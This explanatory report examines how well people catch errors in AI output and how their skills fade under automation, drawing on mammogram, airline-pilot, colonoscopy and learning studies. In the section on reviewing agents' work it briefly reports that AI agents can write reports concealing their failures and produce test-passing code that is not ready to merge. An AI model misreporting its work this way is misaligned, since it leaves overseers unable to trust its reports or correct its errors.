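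The same thing happens to experts at work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to an American hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Neither experiment involved AI, and looking at images differs from checking a written decision, but a reviewer of AI drafts is also looking for errors that most drafts don't contain.

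Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, explains how this can happen without any loss of ability. Suppose that each draft gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong drafts look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer has to choose a threshold above which to question a draft. The threshold that costs least overall is

k = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[R × (1 − p)/p]

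Here d is how far apart right and wrong drafts look on average, in standard deviations, p is the AI's error rate, and R is the cost of questioning a correct draft divided by the cost of missing a wrong one. As p falls, k rises, because a reviewer who knows that errors are rare needs stronger grounds for suspicion and so misses a larger share of them.

In the claims office, 3% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of them. Let d be 3, and assume that a questioned draft goes to a colleague for a second look, so it costs some time but does not cause a wrong decision. The 90% rate then implies that a needless query costs about a seventeenth as much as a missed error. Keeping the reviewers' ability and these costs fixed, the model predicts the following for better versions of the tool:

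| AI error rate | Wrong drafts a year | Share caught | Errors missed a year | Correct drafts questioned a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,000 | 90% | 300 | 4,200 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 82% | 180 | 1,800 |
| 0.3% | 300 | 69% | 90 | 630 |

When the error rate falls from 3% to 1%, the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 10% to 18%, but the number missed still falls from 300 to about 180. The upgrade is worth having, but a proposal that assumed reviewers would still catch 90% of errors would overstate the benefit, because it would forecast only 100 missed errors. The better tool would let through more errors than the old one only if reviewers caught fewer than 70% of them.

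The harm per error can change too. A better AI may stop making obvious mistakes but keep making subtle ones, which are harder to spot and may do more harm. If the average missed error became about 65% more harmful, that would cancel the gain from the upgrade.

### Reviewing code and agents' work

Software firms record every code change and many later bugs, but their records rarely show how many defects a reviewer had the chance to catch. In *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), the analytics company Faros AI reported data on more than 10,000 developers. Where AI use was high, developers merged 98% more pull requests, and reviews took 91% longer. AI adoption was also associated with 9% more bugs per developer. Bugs rose much less than pull requests, so these figures don't show that reviewers let through a larger share of defects. Reviewers may still have done so, since some bugs take a long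 time to surface and heavy users of AI may differ from other teams.

Some developers review AI code strictly. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers working on their own projects accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They knew the code well and would have to keep working with the result, which is not true of every reviewer.

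Other developers take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another 2025 exercise by METR gives reason to doubt the second assumption. An AI agent attempted 18 tasks from open-source projects, and its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of them, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to merge. A firm whose reviewers rely on tests should assume that those reviewers catch few of the defects the tests don't cover.

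Agents ask users for permission as they work. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. An approval log would still record that a person had authorised every step. Agents can also produce reports that conceal their failures, so a reviewer who reads only the final report may not know that anything went wrong.

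Reviewers sometimes don't receive the material they need for a proper check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. These figures cover public releases, and a company may keep better records of its own agents. But if a check depends on information the reviewer doesn't have, the detection rate for that kind of error should start near zero, however skilled the reviewer is.

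### What the human check adds

A reviewer can also make things worse by changing a correct answer. For a yes-or-no decision, the check reduces the number of errors only if

p × D > (1 − p) × w

where p is the AI's error rate, D is the detection rate and w is the share of correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. With 3% errors and 90% detection, the reviewer can spoil up to about 2.8% of the correct answers before the check does more harm than good. With 1% errors and 82% detection, the limit is about 0.8%.

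Dell'Acqua's recruiters were well past that limit. With the AI that was 85% accurate, they were right about 74% of the time, so for every 100 applications they changed about 11 more recommendations from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Collins concludes that people should be removed from simple prediction tasks like this one. Even recruiters with the nearly perfect AI were right only about 85% of the time, because they kept overruling it.

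Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found the same pattern when they pooled 370 results from 106 studies in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone. These results could both occur if people benefit from good advice but follow it too rarely or at the wrong times.

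Combining people with AI tended to improve on people alone when the people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In a study of bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Combinations also did better on tasks that involved creating something than on those that involved choosing between options.

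The human check is therefore worth little when the AI is clearly more accurate, the reviewer sees only the same information, and all errors cost about the same. The recruiters' task met all these conditions. A claims reviewer may be in a stronger position, because they might telephone the claimant or recognise an unusual case that the AI handles badly. Catching a few very expensive errors can also outweigh making some decisions on small claims worse, which an average accuracy score would not show. Some errors, such as a payment that exceeds the policy limit, are much easier to spot than to avoid.

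Review also has a labour cost. At twelve minutes each, reviewing 100,000 claims takes 20,000 hours, or £800,000 at £40 an hour. If reviewers catch 2,700 errors, each catch costs about £300. With the 1% tool they catch about 820, at nearly £1,000 each, and with the 0.3% tool about 210, at more than £3,800 each. As the AI improves, reviewing every small claim becomes hard to justify, even if reviewers stay as skilled as they were. The office could then review only large or unusual claims, though a legal duty to have a person decide would limit that choice.

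### Choosing a starting rate

The best starting estimate of the catch rate comes from the organisation's own staff checking its own kind of work, but even that estimate needs a range. If reviewers catch 180 of 200 planted errors, the catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%.

The analyst should also check how common errors were in the trial. Researchers often plant many errors to save time, which makes reviewers more alert. Suppose reviewers caught 90% of the errors in a trial where a fifth of the drafts were wrong. With d still at 3, the signal detection model above predicts that they would catch about 72% once only 3% of drafts are wrong and they have adjusted. A range of about 70% to 90% would be reasonable for that office. Reviewers may also be unusually suspicious of a new tool. The call-centre agents described earlier perhaps were, since they followed more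 of their tool's suggestions over time.

Without a trial, the analyst can build a rough estimate in steps:

1. Estimate how often staff would get the right answer alone on the cases the AI gets wrong. These may be harder than average. Assume 90% for the claims office.
2. Reduce this for automation bias. In the puzzle experiment, people kept about 69% of their unaided accuracy when the AI was wrong. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment described earlier kept about 55%.
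3. Reduce it again because real errors are rarer than experimental ones. Radiologists caught 88% of the cancers when cancer was common and 70% when it was rare, so they kept about 80%.

Multiplying 90% by 69% and by 80% gives about 50%. Replacing 69% with 55% gives about 40%. The analyst could use 50% as the central estimate and 40% to 90% as the range, applying the top of the range only to errors that are easy to verify. At a 3% error rate, reviewers would miss 1,500 errors a year under the central estimate, compared with 300 at 90%.

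These factors come from different tasks, so multiplying them gives only a rough estimate. The third is probably too severe for the claims office, where errors are more common than cancers are in screening. The range is wide enough that the proposal may succeed at one end and fail at the other, in which case a trial is worth paying for before the board votes. The office should also keep separate rates for its most expensive kinds of error, since a reviewer who catches nearly every wrong sum may still overlook most omitted exclusions.

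## What autopilots did to pilots' skills

An organisation that has estimated its reviewers' starting detection rate still needs to know how that rate will change over the years. Few office workers have used AI long enough to show this, but airline pilots have worked with autopilots for decades. Researchers have measured how well some of them fly in simulators with the automation switched off.

An airliner's autopilot moves the controls, and its autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director calculates how to steer and displays this for the pilot to follow. A flight management computer navigates the route, and a warning system alerts the crew when an instrument fails. Pilots who fly on "raw data" steer by the basic instruments, without the autopilot or the flight director.

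### Flying by hand

*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) reports a simulator experiment on 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline. Ebbatson and colleagues published the experiment in a journal in 2010. With one engine failed and the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle off, the pilots had to follow the radio beams that guide aircraft to the runway, then abandon the landing and climb away. An examiner judged that 78% flew to the standard the airline wanted and that the other 22% were tolerable but noticeably weaker.

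Pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the past month held their airspeed more steadily, but total flying hours did not correlate with any measure of performance. After adjusting for total hours, the correlation between recent manual approaches and airspeed variability was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the remaining variation among pilots.

Pilots had some choice over how often they flew by hand, so the better ones may have done it more. Ebbatson also tested dozens of measures, and some of the weaker correlations are probably due to chance. On the other hand, everyone in the experiment had just passed the annual licence check, which narrowed the range of ability and may have hidden larger differences.

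In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline on a raw-data approach. The short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings in the previous month and the long-haul pilots two or three. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path, although their captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours and the short-haul first officers only 3,400. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience, experience on the same aircraft type or time since flight school.

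The two groups also flew different aircraft, as Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) acknowledged in *Stirring the Pot*, a reanalysis of the same flights. The long-haul pilots flew the larger Airbus A340 and the short-haul pilots the A320, though Airbus designed the two to handle alike. Long-haul pilots were also more likely to accept a small, steady sideways deviation instead of continually correcting it (47% of the time, against 35% for short-haul pilots). Some of their lower precision may therefore reflect a different style of flying.

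*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) reported that seven of 27 long-haul captains drifted outside the limits for holding a licence on a manual approach, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. With so few pilots, that gap could be chance (p = 0.07 on Fisher's exact test). However, the captains' typical deviations were more than twice as large, and that difference was highly significant. The captains were also 20 years older on average, so practice may not explain all of the difference. The group averages nearly match those in *Flying the Needles*, which suggests that some pilots appear in both studies and that an analyst should not count the two studies as independent evidence.

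### Navigating and finding faults

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested both how pilots handled the controls and the thinking that manual flight requires. Their 16 volunteers flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines and averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. All had practised raw-data flying in their early training, but only two still did it at least sometimes.

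The pilots had mostly kept their ability to fly by hand. On the arrival, for instance, they strayed more than 300 feet from 10% of assigned altitudes when flying on raw data and from 2% with the autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Navigation went much worse. The pilots had to navigate with older radio equipment, which they had all learned to use but no longer practised using without the computer's route. Almost all could operate the equipment, but seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. The typical mistake was failing to check the chart, work out the aircraft's position and decide what came next, tasks the flight management computer normally does.

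Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warning system and made three instruments fail. This is close to planting errors for a reviewer to catch, and it shows at which step people went wrong.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Left the assigned altitude or heading, or neared a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
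| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Nearly every pilot noticed each problem. In the first two failures, another cockpit instrument still gave the right reading, but about a third of the pilots did not look at it. All five who failed to check another altimeter drifted off their altitude. A claims reviewer could likewise notice that a draft looks odd but approve it without opening the file. A test that measures only whether reviewers noticed something would not detect this failure.

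Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (r = 0.76). The researchers think that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they follow along while the computer navigates. That is plausible, but less capable pilots may also let their minds wander more. The researchers also doubt that people can stay focused on a system that seldom fails.

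The study tested each pilot once and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much skill anyone had lost. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that gives better evidence. Researchers trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still control the plane well by hand, but their memory for procedures and awareness of position had become significantly worse.

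These results are compatible with the loss of precision among long-haul pilots. A pilot can fly less accurately than before and still stay within 300 feet of the right altitude, and a test of 16 people would easily miss a moderate decline.

### How quickly unused skills fade

Winfred Arthur and colleagues published the best-known general estimate of skill decay in 1998. They combined 189 results from 53 articles in which people learned a skill, stopped using it and took another test. The longer the gap, the more performance tended to fall, with a correlation of −0.51.

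People's skills declined by 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. The decline was 1.02 standard deviations when researchers measured accuracy and 0.33 when they measured speed. An office that tracks only how fast its staff work without the AI may therefore miss most of the decline.

The loss grew unevenly over time. Tatel set out the 1998 results by length of gap and repeated the analysis using only studies of skills with a physical component. The table gives the average change, in standard deviations, and leaves out three same-day results from 1998, which showed no loss.

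| Time without use | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, accuracy on physical skills |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | −1.01 | −0.13 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | −0.75 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | −0.66 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | −0.71 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | −0.18 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | −1.12 |
| More than a year | −1.27 | −2.51 |

A loss of one standard deviation would drop an average performer to about the 16th percentile of the original group. The large first-week loss in the 1998 figures may come partly from artificial tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which the second column excludes. Some rows also rest on little evidence. Half of the 1998 results involved gaps of a week or less, and only 2% involved gaps of more than a year. The −0.18 in the second column comes from two results.

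Studies of workplace training found a smaller loss. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) combined 111 results and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear linear relationship between the loss and how long the training had gone unused.

All these estimates of skill loss may be too low. In Tatel's larger collection of 1,352 results, people did better after the gap in 28% of cases. Many of those gaps were short, but some people had probably practised in the meantime, and others relearned the skill during the test. A reviewer who takes over in an emergency may do harm before relearning the skill.

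### Choosing a retention rate

None of the simulator studies of airline pilots tested the same pilots before and after years of flying with automation, so they can't be used to calculate a skill retention rate. They do give analysts reason to estimate hand-flying and thinking skills separately, and not to assume that a long career protects against skill loss.

A rough number has to come from the general research. In the meta-analysis described earlier, half of the trained gains had gone after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 for speed. If the same proportion disappears each month, the retention rates are

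accuracy: 0.5^(1/6.5) ≈ 90% a month, or 0.5^(12/6.5) ≈ 28% a year

speed: 0.5^(1/13) ≈ 95% a month, or 0.5^(12/13) ≈ 53% a year

These rates apply to the gain from training, so someone who has lost all of it is back at a beginner's level and may still get some answers right. The assumption that people lose a constant proportion of the gain is also unproven, and was made for convenience. Tatel fitted a straight line, which implies that the whole gain in accuracy is gone after about 15 months, whereas losing a constant proportion would leave 20% of it.

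The retention rates also assume almost no use, so the office should apply them only to the parts of the job that staff have stopped doing. Staff still read policies, so a rate close to 100% is reasonable for that skill. If they never work out a payment from scratch, 30% to 50% a year is a defensible first guess. The analyst should also try lower rates, because working out a payment is a mental skill rather than a physical one, and higher rates, because Tatel found that even occasional practice or testing slowed the loss of accuracy. Once the office has tested its own staff, it should replace the guess with the results.

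### Asiana Airlines flight 214

In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit the sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot at the controls was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777.

The US National Transportation Safety Board listed four errors as the probable cause. The crew mismanaged the descent, and the pilot flying unintentionally turned off the automatic airspeed control. The crew then failed to monitor the airspeed adequately and were slow to abandon the landing once they knew they were too low and too slow.

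The board also listed five contributing factors. Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not adequately described the complexities of the autothrottle and autopilot. The crew communicated about those systems in a non-standard way. The pilot flying had too little training in visual approaches, the instructor supervised him inadequately, and the crew were tired. The board recommended that Asiana let its pilots fly manually more often, both in training and on normal flights.

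The investigators thus did not name skill decay as the cause. NASA training slides likewise classify the accident as a failure of monitoring or understanding, and list "atrophied skills" as a separate problem. But according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Do pilots rely too much on automated flying?*, the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation, who audits the aviation regulator, cited the crash as evidence that pilots who usually fly with automation can make errors when something unexpected happens.

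An analyst should be equally careful before blaming a workplace failure on oversight erosion. If the claims office discovers a run of bad approvals, its staff may have misunderstood what the tool was checking, in which case more practice at settling claims by hand would not help them much.

### What the regulators did

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, had raised the issue six months before the crash. In *Manual Flight Operations*, a January 2013 alert to airlines, it reported an increase in manual handling errors, warned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills, and encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate. According to a summary by the National Business Aviation Association, NBAA (2013), the FAA suggested doing this when the workload was low. Gan and Gan recount that later that year a joint government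 and industry working group also recommended that airlines give pilots opportunities to practise.

DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) examined whether the FAA was properly overseeing pilots' use of automation and their manual flying. The audit drew on interviews with managers at nine of 81 airlines, according to Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016). The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time. But the auditors found that the agency had no sufficient process for assessing how well pilots monitored the automation or flew by hand, as AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016) reported. Gan and Gan note that the FAA was also poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually, though it had advised airlines to encourage manual flying three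 years earlier.

American airline pilots do have to meet one firm requirement. They may not serve unless they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. This is a practice floor, meaning a required minimum of practice or testing that keeps a skill current. (Nuclear regulators count whole shifts worked instead.)

The long-haul pilots in *Flying the Needles* would have met the American minimum easily, since their monthly averages imply roughly seven to ten landings in 90 days. They still flew less precisely than their short-haul colleagues. The rule also does not cover navigating without the computer or diagnosing a failed instrument, which gave the 747 pilots the most trouble. A minimum practice requirement can therefore be too low or require practice in the wrong skill.

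In a later alert, the FAA asked airlines to include manual flying in their operating policies, ground training and proficiency checks. It issued a broader circular on managing the flight path in November 2022. The European regulator, EASA, revised its bulletin in June 2025. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the revised version, refers airlines to the FAA circular.

### The net effect on safety

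The same regulators say automation has made flying safer. EASA says it has contributed substantially to safety by making routine procedures more timely and precise. Its original bulletin, EASA (2013), adds that automation reduces the opportunity for error and leaves crews with more attention for monitoring.

Accident records fit that judgement. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death on a commercial flight fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. This 39-fold improvement came as cockpits became highly automated. Engines, weather radar, air traffic control and training also improved, so automation accounts for only part of the gain. But any harm from weaker manual skills was small compared with the combined gains.

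Evidence of skill loss is therefore a poor argument for removing the autopilot, and these regulators asked airlines to keep the automation and add practice. An economic case for AI should likewise compare at least three options: working without the AI, using it without any provision for maintaining skills, and using it while paying for practice. Comparing only the first two may lead to wrongly rejecting a useful tool, or adopting it without a cheap safeguard.

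### What applies to offices, hospitals and software teams

The closest parallel is work in which people rarely take over from the machine or practise without it. A software team whose coding agent is unavailable during a serious fault resembles a crew that has lost its flight management computer. The developers may still write code fluently but struggle to work out what state the system is in and what to do next. Doctors face a similar risk, as the earlier colonoscopy study suggests. Most review work requires the kind of thinking that the 747 pilots did badly and little of the hand control they retained.

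Staff may also misjudge how well they would manage without the AI. Haslbeck and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which pilots rated their manual flying more highly than their simulator performance justified.

Other features of review work should slow the loss. An autopilot seldom fails, but in the claims office 3% of drafts are wrong, so a reviewer who handles 40 a day meets about one error daily. A reviewer who finds out which drafts were wrong gets regular practice at catching errors. Claims can also usually wait while a reviewer consults the file or a colleague, whereas a pilot near a stall has only seconds to react.

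Aviation also has mandatory licences, regular checks and simulators, which most offices lack. Pilots can rehearse dangerous failures in the simulators, which record every deviation. The approach studies could measure exactly when a pilot had flown outside the limits. In an office, two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a claim decision or a piece of software is acceptable, so the organisation has to agree what counts as an error before it can measure a decline. Hospitals fall in between, since doctors hold licences and can practise some procedures on simulators, but the right diagnosis may be uncertain for months.

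An office can build a modest simulator from old claims whose correct outcomes it knows, and a software team can replay past faults on a copy of its system. No regulator requires either to do this.

Casner and colleagues also warn that their finding about hand control depends on pilots having mastered the skill before they relied on automation, and may not hold if airlines cut back that training. A retention rate can therefore be applied to claims staff who settled cases by hand for years before the AI arrived, but not to recruits who have only reviewed drafts.

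## Skill loss and learning when people work with AI

Only a few researchers have measured experienced workers' unaided skill before and after AI arrived, and the best-known results come from four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The clinics installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared how often doctors found adenomas without the software before and after they started using it.

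### The Polish colonoscopy study

The clinics began using the software in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. It turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared about three months of these unaided procedures with about three months from before the software arrived. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after its arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool.

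Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The drop is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

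The harm to patients may be smaller than this suggests. In both periods the doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 colonoscopies. But advanced adenomas are rare, so the data can't rule out a fall of about three per 100.

A few doctors account for much of the decline. The five women's adenoma detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them the women's. Budzyń and colleagues advise caution about results for individual doctors, since some did few procedures. Rates also fell most at the two clinics where they started highest, and unusually high rates tend to fall back even when nothing has changed.

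### What else could explain the drop

Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, partway through the second period. This freed appointments for other patients, and the clinics did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in that period, up from 795 in the first. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time. The doctors may not have been much busier overall, since they did fewer screening procedures, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

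The patients also differed between the two periods. Those in the second were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but not fully for why patients had come, because the reason was missing for more than a third of them.

Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with decades of experience could lose an ability in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. The doctors also did nearly half of the second period's procedures without the software, so they kept practising. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may focus on other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They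 consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov infer from this that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. A doctor who still doesn't search systematically when the software is off will miss growths they could have recognised.

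A forecast depends heavily on whether the doctors lost skill or changed their habits. Their unaided detection fell by about 21% of its starting level. An analyst who treats that fall as skill decay that repeats every three months will forecast a 61% loss within a year. None of the studies of doctors found a loss close to that. If habits explain the fall, the loss should come mostly early and then level off, and some time without the tool may reverse it.

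In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori described the study as a way of generating hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. They also agreed that the loss might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, growths that the study left out and that take more mental effort to detect.

### The right baseline for the benefit

With the software on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was 2.9 points higher than on days without it (22.4%) but 3.1 points lower than before the software arrived (28.4%). Neither difference is statistically clear, but the choice of baseline can determine whether an economic case shows a benefit or a loss. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the value of AI because doctors in the comparison group had already become used to it.

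*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a much larger American study that largely avoids this problem. The study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals and clinics, and compared 269 doctors at 42 randomly selected sites that had received AI with 547 doctors at 97 control sites. AI raised adenoma detection among doctors of every skill level. Because the comparison doctors worked at other sites, getting used to the AI is unlikely to have lowered their results.

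Both results can be true. Doctors may find more growths with AI than they did before they had it, but fewer than before when it is off. The total harm depends on how often it is off and how well doctors notice what it misses, which neither study measured.

### Later evidence from Norway and Japan

*Augmentation or erosion?* identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI. Two other colonoscopy studies are relevant, and neither found a decline.

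*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across in 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
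|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided results had changed significantly by the end.

This is reassuring, but it contradicts the Polish result less directly than it first appears to. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a decline nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. The Norwegian count leaves out the smallest polyps, and the Polish doctors' drop may have been mostly in minor growths, since they found as many advanced adenomas as before. The less experienced doctors were also, on average, 17 months further on by the last phase, and they might have improved over that time anyway,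 which could hide a loss.

The Polish doctors were also tested while they were alternating between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians were tested after they had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI.

The Japanese study makes that explanation less certain. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a hospital that put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms for three years. The researchers analysed 4,712 procedures and found that detection without AI did not decline, even though the hospital was using AI in other rooms. This was only one hospital, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

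Together, the three studies support a range from no loss to a loss of about a fifth in experienced doctors' unaided detection. The low end deserves more weight, because two of the studies found no decline and the decline in the third has several other possible explanations.

### Accountants and cancer specialists

Office workers can also lose skills over years without anyone noticing. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied a company that stopped using software that had automated its accounting for fixed assets, such as equipment. It became clear only then how much of the underlying work the accountants had forgotten, and they had to relearn it. The software was not modern AI, but fixed-asset accounting is much more like settling claims than a colonoscopy is.

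Upol Ehsan and colleagues (2026) followed cancer specialists who used AI for a year. The specialists became more efficient at first, but later said their judgement had gradually dulled. Neither study gives an analyst a percentage to use, but both suggest that asking managers whether work is going smoothly is a poor way to tell whether people are keeping their skills.

### Beginners who learn less

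The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had all programmed before, more than half of them for at least seven years, but the programming library was new to them. An experienced employee can be in the same position whenever a rule or product changes.

On the quiz afterwards, developers who had used AI averaged 50% and those who had worked without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked developers to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. They had not planned to compare scores by question type, so this result needs repeating. But debugging is the part of the quiz most like reviewing an AI's work.

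Learning did not require much extra time. Seven developers who asked the assistant only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes on average and scored 65%, almost the same as people without AI. Four who handed over all the coding finished in 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. The four who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code did worst, taking 31 minutes and scoring 24%. These groups are tiny, but the last result suggests that office staff may not learn to check work if AI does the checking for them.

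In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers asked 55 students to recall a line of code they had submitted. Immediately after the session, 85% of those who had worked without AI could do so accurately, compared with 48% of those who had used it. After 48 hours, the figures were 65% and 45%, and 41% of the AI group could not recall any line. The AI group had also spent less time on at least one task, an average of 5.9 minutes against 11.4, so some of the difference may come from having less time with the code.

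Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of GPT-4 in high-school mathematics classes in Turkey. One was a standard chatbot and the other gave hints that teachers had designed. According to Yao's summary, the standard chatbot raised students' grades on practice problems by 48% but lowered their grades by 17% on an exam taken without AI. The version that gave hints also raised practice grades, but without that loss on the exam.

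Emma Wiles and colleagues gave non-technical consultants AI for data-science tasks and compared its effect to an exoskeleton, which makes the wearer stronger only while they have it on. Shen and Tamkin recount that the consultants' new abilities did not last once they lost access. An employer therefore can't count good assisted work as evidence that staff are ready to check such work themselves. This isn't oversight erosion, however, because the consultants had no data-science skill to lose.

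People may also become less willing to persist with a problem. In Liu's randomised trials, people who had used AI were more likely to give up when they had to work without it. A claims reviewer who gives up sooner would miss errors that take several minutes to trace, even if they knew how to find them.

### Beginners who learn more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and about 70% of those students did. Everyone then took a test without AI.

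Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. Rule-breaking by some students may account for about a fifth of this gain. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group still scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%. The later gain is less certain (p = 0.068), but the AI group also wrote better essays without help that day.

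How students used the AI seemed to matter. Most used it to explain ideas, and they still had an advantage a week later. The few who had it write their first essay earned higher marks on that essay, but they had lost the advantage when they wrote the second one alone. This comparison is weak because only 9% of the AI users, probably six or seven students, had the AI write the essay.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Many experiments in this field use tutors designed for teaching, so an employer shouldn't expect the same gain from an ordinary work tool.

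The results for programming are less encouraging. Maier and colleagues pooled ten studies and found a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (interval −0.18 to 0.47). The near-zero effect mentioned earlier, for exams taken without AI, has an interval of −0.36 to 0.24, so the true effect could be a moderate loss or a smaller gain.

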